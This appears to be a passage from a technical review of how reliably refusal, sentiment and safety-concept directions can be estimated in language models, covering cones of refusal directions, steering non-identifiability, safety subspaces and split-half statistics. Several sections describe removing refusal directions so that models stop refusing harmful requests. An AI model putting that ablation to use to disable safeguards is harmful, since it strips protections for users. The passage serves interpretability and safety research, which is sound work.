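(1/20) × 0.95 + (19/20) × 0.30 ≈ 0.33

Real candidates differ in quality, and neighbouring layers tend to succeed or fail on the same prompts, so the gap will usually be smaller.

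The choice of layers in the faithfulness study was especially vulnerable to this problem. The test set for the Stanford cue on GPQA contained 139 responses from Gemma-3 12B. With that many responses, the AUROC of a useless classifier has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 48 independent useless classifiers, one for each of the model's layers, would therefore score about 0.61, the same as the selected layer. The layers are not independent, so chance alone would usually produce a somewhat lower maximum, but a score of 0.61 is still little reason to prefer one layer to another. The other three cues had scores of 0.64 to 0.66, which are harder to attribute to chance. Nguyen and colleagues call their selection rule weak and acknowledge that it confounds the layer with the cue and dataset.

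Results for refusal directions are more reassuring about the choice of layer. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) took candidate directions from five token positions at every layer and selected among them using 100 harmful and 100 harmless validation prompts. It compared two selection rules for the same steering method, one based on the model's output and the other on its activations. In the seven models where both rules produced a choice, the selected layers were at most one apart. The rules chose the same token position in only four of these models, and the same layer and position in only two. The comparison varied the rule but not the prompts, so it does not measure how often a new validation set would change the choice.

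Evidence that a selection rule works can also be misleading. Henry proposed taking directions from the end of a segment, after most of the turning is over, and tested this by removing the direction there and measuring how much of the concept's separation remained at the final layer. This beat removal at a control layer in 94.5 per cent of cases. But the proposed method often removed directions at several layers, including deep ones, while the control used only one. When Henry matched the control to the method in both number of layers and depth, the success rate fell to 53.3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance.

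A resampling test should therefore repeat the selection on each resample and record how often each layer and position is selected. If the selected layers differ between two runs, the analyst can also compute both runs' directions at each of those layers and compare them within each layer. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly compared directions within each layer before averaging the cosines. Averaging the vectors over layers before comparing them changed their results by a factor of about eight.

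## Several refusal directions that fit the same behaviour

Resampling prompts can show whether an estimated direction is stable, but not whether it is the only one that controls the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction was enough to control refusal in each of their models, which leaves open whether others would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others and found many.

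### Directions found by optimisation

Wollschläger and colleagues define a refusal direction by its effects instead of by an average. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. They express these properties as a loss function and minimise it by gradient descent from a random starting vector. They do this for seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

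The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. Removing the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for the optimised direction. The difference in means therefore seems to include components that the model uses for something other than refusal.

However, the two kinds of direction are not independent. The optimisation needs target responses, which Wollschläger and colleagues generated by steering each model with its difference in means. The experiment shows that another direction can reproduce the same behaviour, but not that a search without the difference in means would have found it.

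### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N and consider every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. These combinations form a cone. The λs cannot be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would make refusal less likely. A four-dimensional cone therefore contains only a sixteenth of the directions in the rank-4 subspace it spans.

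They tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing each one from the model's activations. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. They suggest this may be because larger models have more coordinates (5,120 in the largest Qwen model, 1,536 in the smallest). In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

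These cones are notable for their width, since their edges are at right angles. A narrow cone would be expected, because directions very close to one that works should also work. Even so, a single true direction u could produce much of this pattern. If u lies in the middle of a four-dimensional cone, each edge has a cosine of 1/2 with it, and removing an edge direction removes only a quarter of an activation's component along u. Removing a direction drawn at random from the cone removes 73 per cent on average. Most sampled directions would then work well, but those near the edges would work poorly, and the edges would get worse as the cone's dimension N grew. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the edges tend to degrade first.

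### Orthogonal directions that still interact

Directions that do not affect one another are better evidence for several mechanisms, but orthogonal directions can still affect one another. If directions r and v are orthogonal, removing v at one layer leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer. Later layers take the altered activation as input, however, so they may write a different amount along r. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means and found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

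They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v satisfy it if, at every layer,

cos(x, r) = cos(x′, r)

where x is the ordinary activation and x′ is the activation when v has been removed at that layer and all earlier ones. The same must hold with r and v exchanged. The optimisation enforces this only approximately, by penalising changes in the cosines at the last token of harmful instructions.

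Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a direction independent of the difference in means, then for another independent of both, and so on. Each new direction tended to affect refusal less than the one before, though still much more than random vectors did. This may be because the model contains only a few independent directions, or because the search gets harder as constraints accumulate. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together affected refusal more than removing one, and removing four or more affected it more than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers gave no such gain.

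These results make it unlikely that the directions are all noisy copies of one vector. They do not show that the model makes several decisions to refuse, because later layers could still combine independent directions into one decision. That would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that different categories of refusal have distinct directions, all with nearly the same effect on whether the model refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that optimising every direction towards the same example responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

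### What a difference in means estimates when there is a cone

Suppose harmful requests shift activations along four perpendicular refusal directions by average amounts a₁ to a₄. The difference in means is then

μ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄

plus anything else that separates the two prompt sets. More prompts make the estimate of this mixture more precise, but the mixture itself depends on the prompts. If the amounts are (3, 1, 1, 1) in one dataset and (1, 1, 1, 3) in another, the two true means have a cosine of 8/12, or 0.67. Both lie inside the cone, and both could control refusal. The corrected cosine of 0.74 between refusal directions from two datasets in Gemma-2-9B could have arisen in this way, although differences in vocabulary or style would also explain it.

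We cannot tell from an average how many directions went into it, but we might be able to tell from variation between prompts, if some requests mainly involve b₁ and others b₂. In the forum post *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, Winninger (2025) grouped 1,271 harmful prompts into 74 topics and computed a difference in means for each topic. The cosines between these directions were around 0.3. With about 17 prompts per topic, sampling error alone would produce such low cosines only if the noise ratio were about 40, compared with 2.7 for refusal in Gemma-2, so the topics probably have different directions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) later presented a faster way to find a multi-dimensional refusal subspace, starting from a classifier's direction.

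If the four amounts always rise and fall together, no set of contrast prompts can separate the directions, so interventions are needed. Contrast prompts can also miss a direction. Harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation along any direction perpendicular to the difference in means, at the layer and token where the means are taken. A comparison of averages therefore cannot detect the perpendicular refusal direction that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised, even with unlimited prompts.

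### Whether behaviour can single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits with respect to its activation at one layer. For small α, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately αJv. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

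J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, even though they can point in very different directions.

The algebra is correct, but it requires the Jacobian J to have a nonzero vector in its null space. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the activation's d coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath put typical vocabularies at about 50,000 tokens and d at 2,000 to 8,000, so J can have rank d, and then its null space contains only the zero vector. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and their definition of equivalence requires identical outputs on every prompt, so a single v₀ would have to be in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian.

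Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank of J is much lower than d in practice, but they did not measure J. They collected activations from 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix, and counted its singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 coordinates, and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 2,048. A covariance matrix from 200 prompts cannot have a rank above 199, whatever the rank of J. It also describes where activations vary, whereas J describes what the later layers respond to, and those layers could respond strongly to changes in a direction along which activations hardly vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two matrices have the same null space.

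Their measurements suggest that typical perpendicular directions are far from the null space. Adding a vector in the null space would not move the logits, to first order. When they added random vectors perpendicular to v and of the same length, the logits moved 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as when they added v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, dividing the distance between the logits under v and under v plus the perpendicular vector by the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector alone. This ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, which they take as evidence that perpendicular vectors are less disruptive than random ones. But the second distance includes the effects of both removing v and adding the random vector. If these effects are equally large and unrelated, the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even when there is no null space and the perpendicular vector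 changes the logits as much as the random one.

Yet the random vectors barely changed the traits being studied, such as formality and politeness. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the average trait score by 0.05 to 0.21 standard deviations. This may be because a trait score is a single number, so to first order it responds to only one direction in activation space. A random vector is almost perpendicular to that direction, so it can change the logits a great deal and barely affect the score. The equivalence was less clear in a test across prompt types, where the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers for those traits.

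This suggests a version of the argument that does not depend on the rank of J. An experiment that measures k average scores constrains a small steering vector in at most k dimensions and leaves at least d − k free. A refusal rate is one score, so it cannot determine a single vector. The full set of logits on many prompts might be enough to do so.

The difference in means, μ, is still a well-defined vector once an analyst has specified the model, layer, token position and two prompt populations, and estimates from larger and larger samples converge to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath count two vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs, but the analyst can also observe the activations, which determine μ. Successful steering, however, cannot establish that μ is the only direction through which the model represents refusal.

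### Why estimators disagree even with unlimited prompts

Different estimators can also estimate different quantities. The difference in means, μ, ignores how much activations vary within each class. Fisher's discriminant, the standard discriminant direction, gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot. It is Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the within-class covariance.

Suppose the mean difference is (3, 1) and, within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 9 and 1. Fisher's discriminant is then (1/3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the mean difference. For normally distributed activations, the discriminant separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the mean difference. This example has no sampling error, so more prompts would not bring the two directions closer together. If the larger variance were 100 times the smaller one, the cosine could be as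 low as 0.2, depending on the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions that connects the two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

As λ decreases, the direction moves from the mean difference towards the discriminant. The experiments covered 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself, for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Steering effects were compared at equal side effects, measured by how much each intervention changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

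Classification worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per coordinate, with a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction that classified best had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the direction that classified best steered about as well as the mean difference, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to using different texts for classification and steering. Directions near the discriminant end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference.

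Some of that gap may be estimation error. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than coordinates, so their estimate of Σ has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the formula gives the part of the mean difference outside the span of the within-class variation, which is not Fisher's discriminant. Correcting for covariance did raise AUROC on held-out data, so it captured something real. Sadeghi and Becker did not test refusal, but the same effect may partly explain the cosine of 0.68 that Khindkar and Povarova found between a classifier's direction and a difference in means. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* likewise reports that, in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, the refusal vector separated examples best but was unreliable as a causal intervention.

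In the 2025 forum post, Winninger noted that probes trained with different random seeds found different refusal directions. Winninger told a reader that this was probably due to the original dataset, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity, so the probes may have overfitted or got stuck in local minima.

The small dataset is a good explanation for why the probes point in different directions. Local minima don't explain it, because the loss of a linear probe like this one is convex. With plain gradient descent, every update is a weighted sum of the training activations. The 120 activations span at most 120 dimensions, so training never changes the part of the random starting vector that lies outside that span. Two probes can therefore classify every example correctly and still point in different directions. If the seeds shared the same examples, this difference is not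 sampling error, and resampling the prompts with a fixed seed would miss it. Penalising the length of the weight vector removes the leftover component and gives a unique solution.

The strength of the penalty also affects how stable the direction is. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) retrained probes 20 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the data. Across 18 combinations of model and concept, the median agreement between runs was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Methods based on averaging, including the difference in means, were more stable still. But overlap between the training subsets raises all these figures. Two random subsets that each contain 80 per cent of the data would give differences in means with an expected cosine of about 0.8 even if the data were pure noise. The corresponding value for a trained probe may be different, but an agreement of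 0.81 is weak evidence of a stable direction.

### Whether a safety subspace is specific to safety

An estimated subspace might be stable and affect refusal without being specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. In their activation experiment, they gave each model 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. For each dataset, they stacked the activations at one layer into a matrix and kept the leading singular directions that together accounted for a chosen share of the total squared length. They measured the overlap between these subspaces as the average squared cosine of their principal angles.

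If harmful prompts had a subspace of their own, the two harmful datasets should overlap more with each other than with mathematics. This was not consistently the case, and sometimes a harmful dataset overlapped more with mathematics. All the overlaps were above chance for random subspaces. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "not linearly separable" in language models.

That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. Suppose harmful and harmless activations vary along the same 20 directions, with variance 100 in each, and differ along one further direction, where one class has the value +1 and the other −1. That direction separates the classes perfectly but accounts for only 0.05 per cent of the activations' squared length. The leading subspaces of the two classes would therefore omit it and overlap completely. They would also overlap completely if they included it, because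 a subspace contains both +1 and −1 along each of its directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also do not mention centring the activations, so an average activation common to all prompts could account for some of the overlap. The two harmful datasets may also differ in format, which would lower their overlap with each other.

The experiment is better evidence against the narrower claim that the directions holding most of the activation on harmful prompts are specific to harm. Ponkshe and colleagues found something similar in the weights. They restricted later fine-tuning updates to the leading directions of the weight change made by alignment training. With a quarter of the directions in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics was 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for randomly chosen directions. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the harmfulness score was 1.80 on a scale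 from 1 to 5, compared with 1.66 for random directions. The leading directions made both kinds of training more effective, so the model seems to be generally sensitive to them.

Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with steering, because a direction can strongly affect refusal in one model without belonging to a stable subspace that encodes only safety. The label "safety subspace" suggests that such a stable subspace exists, but the usual evidence supports only a description such as "the main differences between these harmful and harmless prompts at layer 20". To justify the label, researchers would need to compare the subspace with others of the same rank from unrelated contrasts, such as English and French. Removing the safety subspace should change refusals much more than removing the others does, without having a larger effect on the model's other abilities.

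## How to measure stability, tested on sentiment in three languages

Many of the stability figures so far were hard to interpret because samples overlapped, layers differed or prompts shared topics. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems. It studies sentiment, but the same method would work for refusal or honesty.

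### Keeping topics whole

Native speakers of English, Hausa and Yoruba wrote 100 pairs of messages in each language, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. One message in each pair expressed pleasure and the other annoyance. Said and colleagues ran the messages through three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and a fourth model, AfroLlama.

They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement at that layer. They split the fifteen topics at random into groups of seven and eight, computed a difference in means from each group, and took the cosine between the two. The split-half agreement is the average cosine over 100 such splits. All four pairs on a topic stayed in the same group, so a shared topic could not raise the score.

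They then repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, for twenty splits of the topics into groups of ten and fifteen. The table gives the range across the four models for final-token activations.

| | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, main division | 0.74–0.87 | 0.59–0.76 | 0.10–0.40 |
| Median agreement, twenty divisions | 0.75–0.88 | 0.48–0.66 | 0.10–0.39 |
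| Number of different layers chosen | 4–5 | 3–9 | 6–13 |
| Classifier accuracy, main division | 0.97–1.00 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.63–0.74 |

The languages ranked in the same order in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer. This ranking also matched their order by tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which was highest in Yoruba. Said and colleagues do not claim that fertility causes the difference, since the languages also differ in other ways, such as how much of each the models saw in training.

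The main results, which used about 30 pairs per group, imply noise ratios of roughly 4 to 11 in English, 9 to 21 in Hausa and 45 to 270 in Yoruba. In the noisiest case, two estimates would need about 2,400 pairs each, spread over 600 topics, to agree at 0.9. That figure assumes there is a common direction to find, which is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the measured agreement, −0.10 to 0.30, includes zero.

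In three of the four models, the main division happened to give the highest Hausa agreement of all twenty divisions. A study with only one division could not have shown that this agreement was unusually high.

### Accurate classifiers with unstable directions

The noisiest case was Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, with agreement of only 0.101. A linear classifier at the same layer still labelled 62.5 per cent of messages correctly, and the interval for its accuracy excluded chance.

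Sampling theory explains how both can be true. At a noise ratio of 270, a difference in means from 30 pairs has a cosine of about 0.32 with the true direction. Projecting a new pair's difference onto this estimate recovers about a third of the true signal, plus noise. If the noise is spread evenly over 100 to 500 dimensions, the projection has the right sign for about 58 to 67 per cent of pairs. A second estimate would be about as accurate, even though it would point almost at right angles to the first.

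High accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable direction either. In Gemma 4 12B, a classifier labelled 99 per cent of English messages correctly. But when Said and colleagues trained classifiers on separate halves of the evaluation topics, the two weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.40. Differences in means from the same halves had a cosine of 0.81.

The difference in means was more reproducible than the classifier in all 23 comparisons that had a usable layer, and the interval for its advantage excluded zero in 17 of them. The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because Said and colleagues chose each layer to maximise that method's agreement. They also used one fixed regularisation strength for the classifier, which might have been more stable if tuned.

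### A reproducible direction for sentence length

A direction with high agreement can also track something other than sentiment. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, Said and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using only the last token. The layer with the highest agreement, 0.943, then gave a direction whose cosine with a sentence-length direction was 0.997.

They had computed the length direction by averaging the two messages in each pair, which cancels most of the sentiment, and then subtracting the average for shorter pairs from the average for longer ones. Their rule was to reject any layer where the absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.15 or more. No layer passed in this case, so they reported no result.

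One possible cause is a massive activation at the first token. If a coordinate is 1,000 there and near zero elsewhere, its average is about 50 in a message of 20 tokens but about 40 in a message of 25. Any typical difference in length between pleased and annoyed messages would then shift this coordinate in every sample. Said and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they included special tokens in the average, and massive activations often occur on such tokens.

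The threshold of 0.15 is arbitrary. Across four thresholds from 0.10 to 0.25, the choice of layer, or whether any layer was available, changed in eight of 24 combinations of model, language and averaging method. The check covers only length, so a direction that passes could still reflect formality or vocabulary.

### The noise ceiling

Said and colleagues also compared the native texts with translated ones, using a noise ceiling like the one applied earlier to refusal directions. If the errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, the expected cosine between two estimates is a product of three terms:

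cos(â, x̂) ≈ cos(a, x) · cos(â, a) · cos(x̂, x)

Here a and x are the true directions for the two datasets, and â and x̂ are their estimates. The last two terms make up the ceiling. Neither is observable, but the square of each is the agreement between two independent estimates of the same size, which the Spearman–Brown rule predicts from the split-half figure r as g(r) = 2r/(1 + r). The ceiling is therefore

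h = √(g(r_A) · g(r_X))

where r_A and r_X are the split-half agreements for the two datasets. Charles Spearman published the underlying correction in 1904 for correlations between imperfect measurements.

In Gemma 4 E2B, native Hausa texts had an agreement of 0.703 and machine translations from English had 0.565, so the ceiling on the cosine between their directions is 0.77. Dividing the observed cosine of 0.52 by this ceiling gives an estimated cosine of 0.68 between the true directions, or an angle of 47 degrees.

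Comparing cosines with their ceilings can reverse the conclusion that raw cosines suggest. In the Hausa and Yoruba comparisons, the evidence that translation changes the direction is stronger for machine translation, even though directions from human translations had a lower median cosine with those from native texts (0.338 versus 0.398). Directions from human translations were noisier, and none of the 12 comparisons with a computable interval was clearly below its ceiling, whereas 7 of the 15 for machine translation were. These intervals do not adjust for multiple comparisons.

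The formula fails when the errors are not independent. Said and colleagues also translated the native texts into English and back, and the cosine between the native and back-translated directions exceeded the ceiling in all 15 comparisons. In one, the cosine was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.81, which would imply an impossible cosine of 1.09 between the true directions. Both sets of texts came from the same sentences, so they shared much of their sampling error, which usually raises the observed cosine. A cosine well below the ceiling is therefore still evidence that the directions differ, but one near the ceiling does not establish that they are the same.

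Low reliability also limits what a cosine can show. In Gemma 4 E2B, human translations into Yoruba had a split-half agreement of 0.019, which gives a ceiling of 0.08, so a cosine of 0.06 can't show whether the true directions match. If a split-half agreement is negative, the ceiling is undefined.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) computes its split-half score by dividing the coordinates of the activations, not the prompts, into halves, so the score measures how much the geometry depends on particular coordinates. It is not a noise ceiling and can't be used in this formula.

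### Halving the data for 1,036 concepts

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied split-half tests on a much larger scale. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as truthfulness and lying. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story had a counterpart on the opposite side with the same setup and characters. The concept vector is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, excluding the first 50 tokens of every story.

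The table gives the median agreement between vectors from separate stories in three models. The noise ratios in the last column follow from the agreement formula.

| Stories per side | Sampling | Agreement | Implied noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | each side separately | 0.39–0.47 | 9–13 |
| 128 | each side separately | 0.91–0.93 | 10–13 |
| 250 | matched pairs | 0.988–0.990 | 2.5–3 |
| 500 | matched pairs | 0.994–0.995 | 2.5–3 |

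The noise ratio stays nearly constant from 8 to 128 stories, as the formula predicts. Above 128 stories, it falls by a factor of about four, probably because the larger samples kept matched stories together. A correlation of about 0.75 within pairs would produce this drop. At a noise ratio of 3, reaching an agreement of 0.9 requires 27 matched pairs, compared with about 100 stories per side without matching.

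*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) supports the same formula in a different setting. It contrasts examples of a concept with N random examples and finds that the variance of a difference in means is almost exactly proportional to 1/N.

The safety concepts truthfulness versus lying and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation were among the slowest 5 per cent to converge in every model. Agreement rose more slowly when the stories on the two sides used similar words. As in the sentiment study, classification needed less data than estimating the direction did. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC was already 0.81 to 0.93.

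Random halves of this collection contain the same languages, genres and story-writing models, so agreement between the halves doesn't measure differences between those groups. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from the two models' stories, the median cosine was about 0.87. Sampling noise limits the cosine to about 0.99, so nearly all of the gap from 1 comes from differences between the two sets of stories, equivalent to an angle of about 29 degrees. A vector from one model's stories still classified the other model's stories with an AUROC of at least 0.993.

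Directions estimated from the same stories in different prompt formats had average cosines from 0.90 to 0.98. How much a concept's direction changed with format was only weakly related to how many stories the concept needed, with a correlation of at most 0.13 in absolute value, so resampling could not have identified the concepts that were sensitive to format.

Scherbakov and colleagues also proposed a stricter standard than comparison with random directions. They compared each vector's sampling error with its distance to the nearest other concept, measuring both as sines of angles. To measure the distance between two concepts, they used vectors from different halves of the stories, so that shared noise could not make the concepts look more alike. For every concept in the three models, the distance was more than 2.4 times the error.

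For example, the nearest neighbour of warmth versus coldness in Qwen3-8B is empathy versus indifference. The angle between the two vectors has a cosine of 0.943 and a sine of 0.33. The typical error with all 1,000 stories is about 0.07, so the vectors are clearly distinct.

However, the angle between the warmth and empathy vectors is only 19 degrees, while a typical vector turned 29 degrees when the writer changed. The angle between a warmth vector from one writer's stories and an empathy vector from the other's could therefore partly reflect the change of writer. The two vectors might still turn in the same direction when the writer changes and stay distinct within each writer's stories.

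### Measuring agreement between subspaces

Both studies measured single directions, but the split-half method also works for subspaces if principal angles replace the cosine. Ye and Lim (2014) state in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* that any rotation-invariant distance between subspaces of equal dimension must be a function of these angles. Commonly used functions can give very different distances for the same pair of subspaces.

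Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who steer a model's default language, use two scores on bootstrap resamples. The first is the projection overlap, tr(P₁P₂)/k, where P₁ and P₂ are the projection matrices and k is the rank, which equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The second is one minus the mean sine of those angles. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports only the mean angle. The perturbation theorems instead bound the sine of the largest angle, as does a result in *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026).

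Suppose two ten-dimensional subspaces have nine principal angles of 5 degrees and one of 90 degrees. The second column compares this pair with one whose ten angles are all 19.1 degrees.

| Measure | Nine of 5°, one of 90° | Ten of 19.1° |
|---|---|---|
| Mean angle | 13.5° | 19.1° |
| One minus the mean sine | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Projection overlap | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Sine of the largest angle | 1 | 0.33 |

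The projection overlap is the same in both cases, and the mean angle and mean sine are smaller for the pair that has completely lost a dimension, which makes that pair look more similar. Only the distance based on the largest angle reveals the loss, by reaching its maximum of 1. The analyst loses the most needed part of the subspace if the missing dimension contains the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

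The largest angle is a poor summary on its own. When the spectral gap is small, the last dimension is often unstable, which puts the largest angle near 90 degrees even when the other nine dimensions agree well. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) defines both an averaged similarity and a conservative one based on the largest angle. Reporting all ten angles takes one line and avoids having to choose between the two measures.

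*False Discovery and Its Control in Low-Rank Estimation* (Taeb, Shah and Chandrasekaran, 2018) treats the overlap as a count of dimensions. The sum of the squared cosines between an estimated subspace and the true one measures the estimate's true discoveries, and the rest of its rank measures false ones. If one of the subspaces in the example were the truth, the other would contain 8.9 true dimensions and 1.1 false ones. Their method estimates the subspace on many subsamples and keeps only directions close to most of those estimates. In their experiments, this gave much lower ranks than cross-validation, with similar or better predictions.

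The overlap expected by chance is still k/d, but d counts only the dimensions in which the subspaces can lie. Saha and colleagues first restrict their data to a small set of selected features. If 50 features remained, two random subspaces of rank 5 would overlap at 0.1 on average, however many coordinates the model has.

The analyst should report the rank of both subspaces next to the principal angles, because the angles can all be zero even when the ranks differ. For example, if one half of the prompts gives a subspace of rank 3 that lies inside the rank-10 subspace from the other half, all three principal angles are zero, and so is Ye and Lim's main distance.

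### When jackknife and bootstrap intervals are usable

The 100 random splits in the sentiment study reuse the same fifteen topics, so the spread of their scores is not a standard error. Said and colleagues used the jackknife instead. They removed one topic at a time and recalculated the average agreement T each time. With m topics, the standard error is

SE = √[ ((m − 1)/m) Σⱼ (T₋ⱼ − T̄)² ]

where T₋ⱼ is the agreement without topic j and T̄ is the mean of these values. For fifteen topics, the 95 per cent interval is T ± 2.14 SE. In simulations that included weak signals, heavy tails and correlated noise, such intervals contained the true value 93.3 to 99.7 per cent of the time. The simulations did not cover classifier weights or the noise ceiling.

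These intervals are computed with the layer fixed, so they omit the error from selecting a layer. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, the interval was 0.61 to 0.80, but the median over the twenty divisions was 0.56. The median also fell below the interval in Gemma 4 E4B and AfroLlama.

The bootstrap works well for accuracy or a refusal rate, provided the analyst resamples whole topics and keeps the direction fixed. It fails when every answer is correct. Gemma 4 E4B classified all the English messages correctly, so accuracy was perfect in every resample and the interval was 1.000 to 1.000.

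The bootstrap is much less reliable for eigenvalues and subspaces. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, tested it on simulated data with 1,000 samples. When all the true eigenvalues were equal, the bootstrap overstated the variance of the largest estimated eigenvalue fourfold with 100 coordinates and up to 60-fold with 500. It became accurate only when the largest eigenvalues were far above the rest. Safety studies often have more coordinates than prompts, so they can rely on the bootstrap only if a few directions hold most of the variance.

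*Bootstrap confidence sets for spectral projectors of sample covariance* (2017) provides a way to build a confidence set for the projection matrix of a subspace with a few clearly large eigenvalues. A subspace chosen to hold 95 per cent of the variance will rarely meet that condition. Subsampling topics without replacement avoids the bootstrap's bias in the rank, but the resulting spread only describes the data and is not a confidence interval.

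### A full measurement procedure

An analyst can combine these methods into one procedure, after setting aside some topics for a final test of behaviour.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the prompts by topic | Sampling error across topics | Anything all topics share, such as a template |
| Choose the layer, token position and rank separately in each half | Unstable choices | A confound that leads both halves to the same choice |
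| Report both ranks and all principal angles | Lost or unstable dimensions | Whether those dimensions affect behaviour |
| Add a second dataset and a second format | Dependence on the source or presentation of the prompts | Biases that both datasets or formats share |
| Correct for sampling error | Population differences | Small differences between noisy estimates |
| Compare with length and neighbouring concepts | Known confounds and lack of specificity | Confounds nobody measured |
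| Test behaviour on the reserved topics | Whether the direction has a causal effect | Whether other directions have the same effect |

Prompts should be split by the largest group that could share an error. In each language, three writers covering different topics wrote the messages for Said and colleagues, but incomplete records prevented a split by writer. With better records, an analyst could keep each writer's topics together and test whether a direction carries over to new writers.

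Said and colleagues chose one layer for both halves. Choosing the layer separately in each half, with a further split inside that half, would make the stability measure include the selection error. If the halves give similar estimates at a common layer and rank but different ones at the settings selected in each half, the selection is the main problem, and more prompts for the final estimate may not help. For a subspace, it also helps to measure how much of one half's mean difference lies inside the other half's subspace.

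The second dataset and format should vary one at a time. Running the same prompts in two formats creates shared errors, like those that pushed the back-translated texts above their ceiling. Crossing the halves avoids this. Let â₁ be the direction from the first half of the topics in format A, and b̂₂ the direction from the second half in format B. Then

cos(a, b) ≈ cos(â₁, b̂₂) / √(r_A · r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the split-half agreements within each format. The Spearman–Brown rule is unnecessary because every estimate comes from half the topics. If the formats have agreements of 0.8 and 0.7 and the crossed cosine is 0.6, the true directions have a cosine of about 0.80. All three figures should be averages over the same random splits, at the same layer.

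Subspaces have no equally simple correction, but the analyst can compare the crossed principal angles with those between halves in the same format. If the crossed angles are consistently larger, the format changes the subspace.

The final test should apply the direction from each half to the reserved topics, along with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors matter because they can produce part of the effect themselves. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B away from harmful concepts during jailbreak attempts, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions lowered it to 0.377, about a third of that drop. In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions had almost no effect.

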